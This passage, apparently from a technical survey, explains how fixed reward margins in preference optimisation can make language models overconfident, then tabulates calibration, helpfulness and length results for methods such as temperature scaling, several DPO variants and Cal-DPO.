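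A model can meet these reward targets and still be badly calibrated. A gain of 5 nats multiplies an answer's probability by 148, raising it from 0.1% to about 15%, for example, regardless of how likely the answer is to be correct. For short answers, the target may encourage overconfidence. If the reference model gives the preferred letter in a multiple-choice question a probability of 25%, a gain of only 1.4 nats would raise that probability to 100%. A target of 5 nats would therefore keep pushing the model towards complete certainty.

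The table compares the methods. "Not reported" means that the outcome isn't among a paper's main results.

| Method | Helpfulness | Answer length | Calibration of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Accuracy unchanged | Unchanged if applied only to the reported confidence | ECE 42–60% lower on multiple-choice questions |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | No consistent change in win rate; accuracy 1–4 points higher | Not reported | ECE 65–88% lower on multiple-choice questions |
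| Fine-tuning with a calibration penalty | Win rate of 46–50% against the original model; accuracy 17–23 points higher on the original datasets | Not reported | ECE 36–67% lower on multiple-choice questions |
| DPO on corrected confidence | Factual accuracy higher on LongFact and biographies; win rate not reported | Not reported | AUROC of stated confidence higher on three tests; ECE mixed |
| γ-PO with SimPO | Length-controlled win rate 1.1–5.7 points above SimPO | Not reported | Not reported |
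| AlphaDPO | Length-controlled win rate 1.0–3.1 points above SimPO | Not reported | Not reported |
| UNM-DPO, length-normalised, 8B model | Win rate of 65–68% against DPO | 2–4% shorter than DPO | Not reported |
| Cal-DPO | Better than DPO on reasoning benchmarks | Not reported | Not reported; calibrates the scale of the reward |
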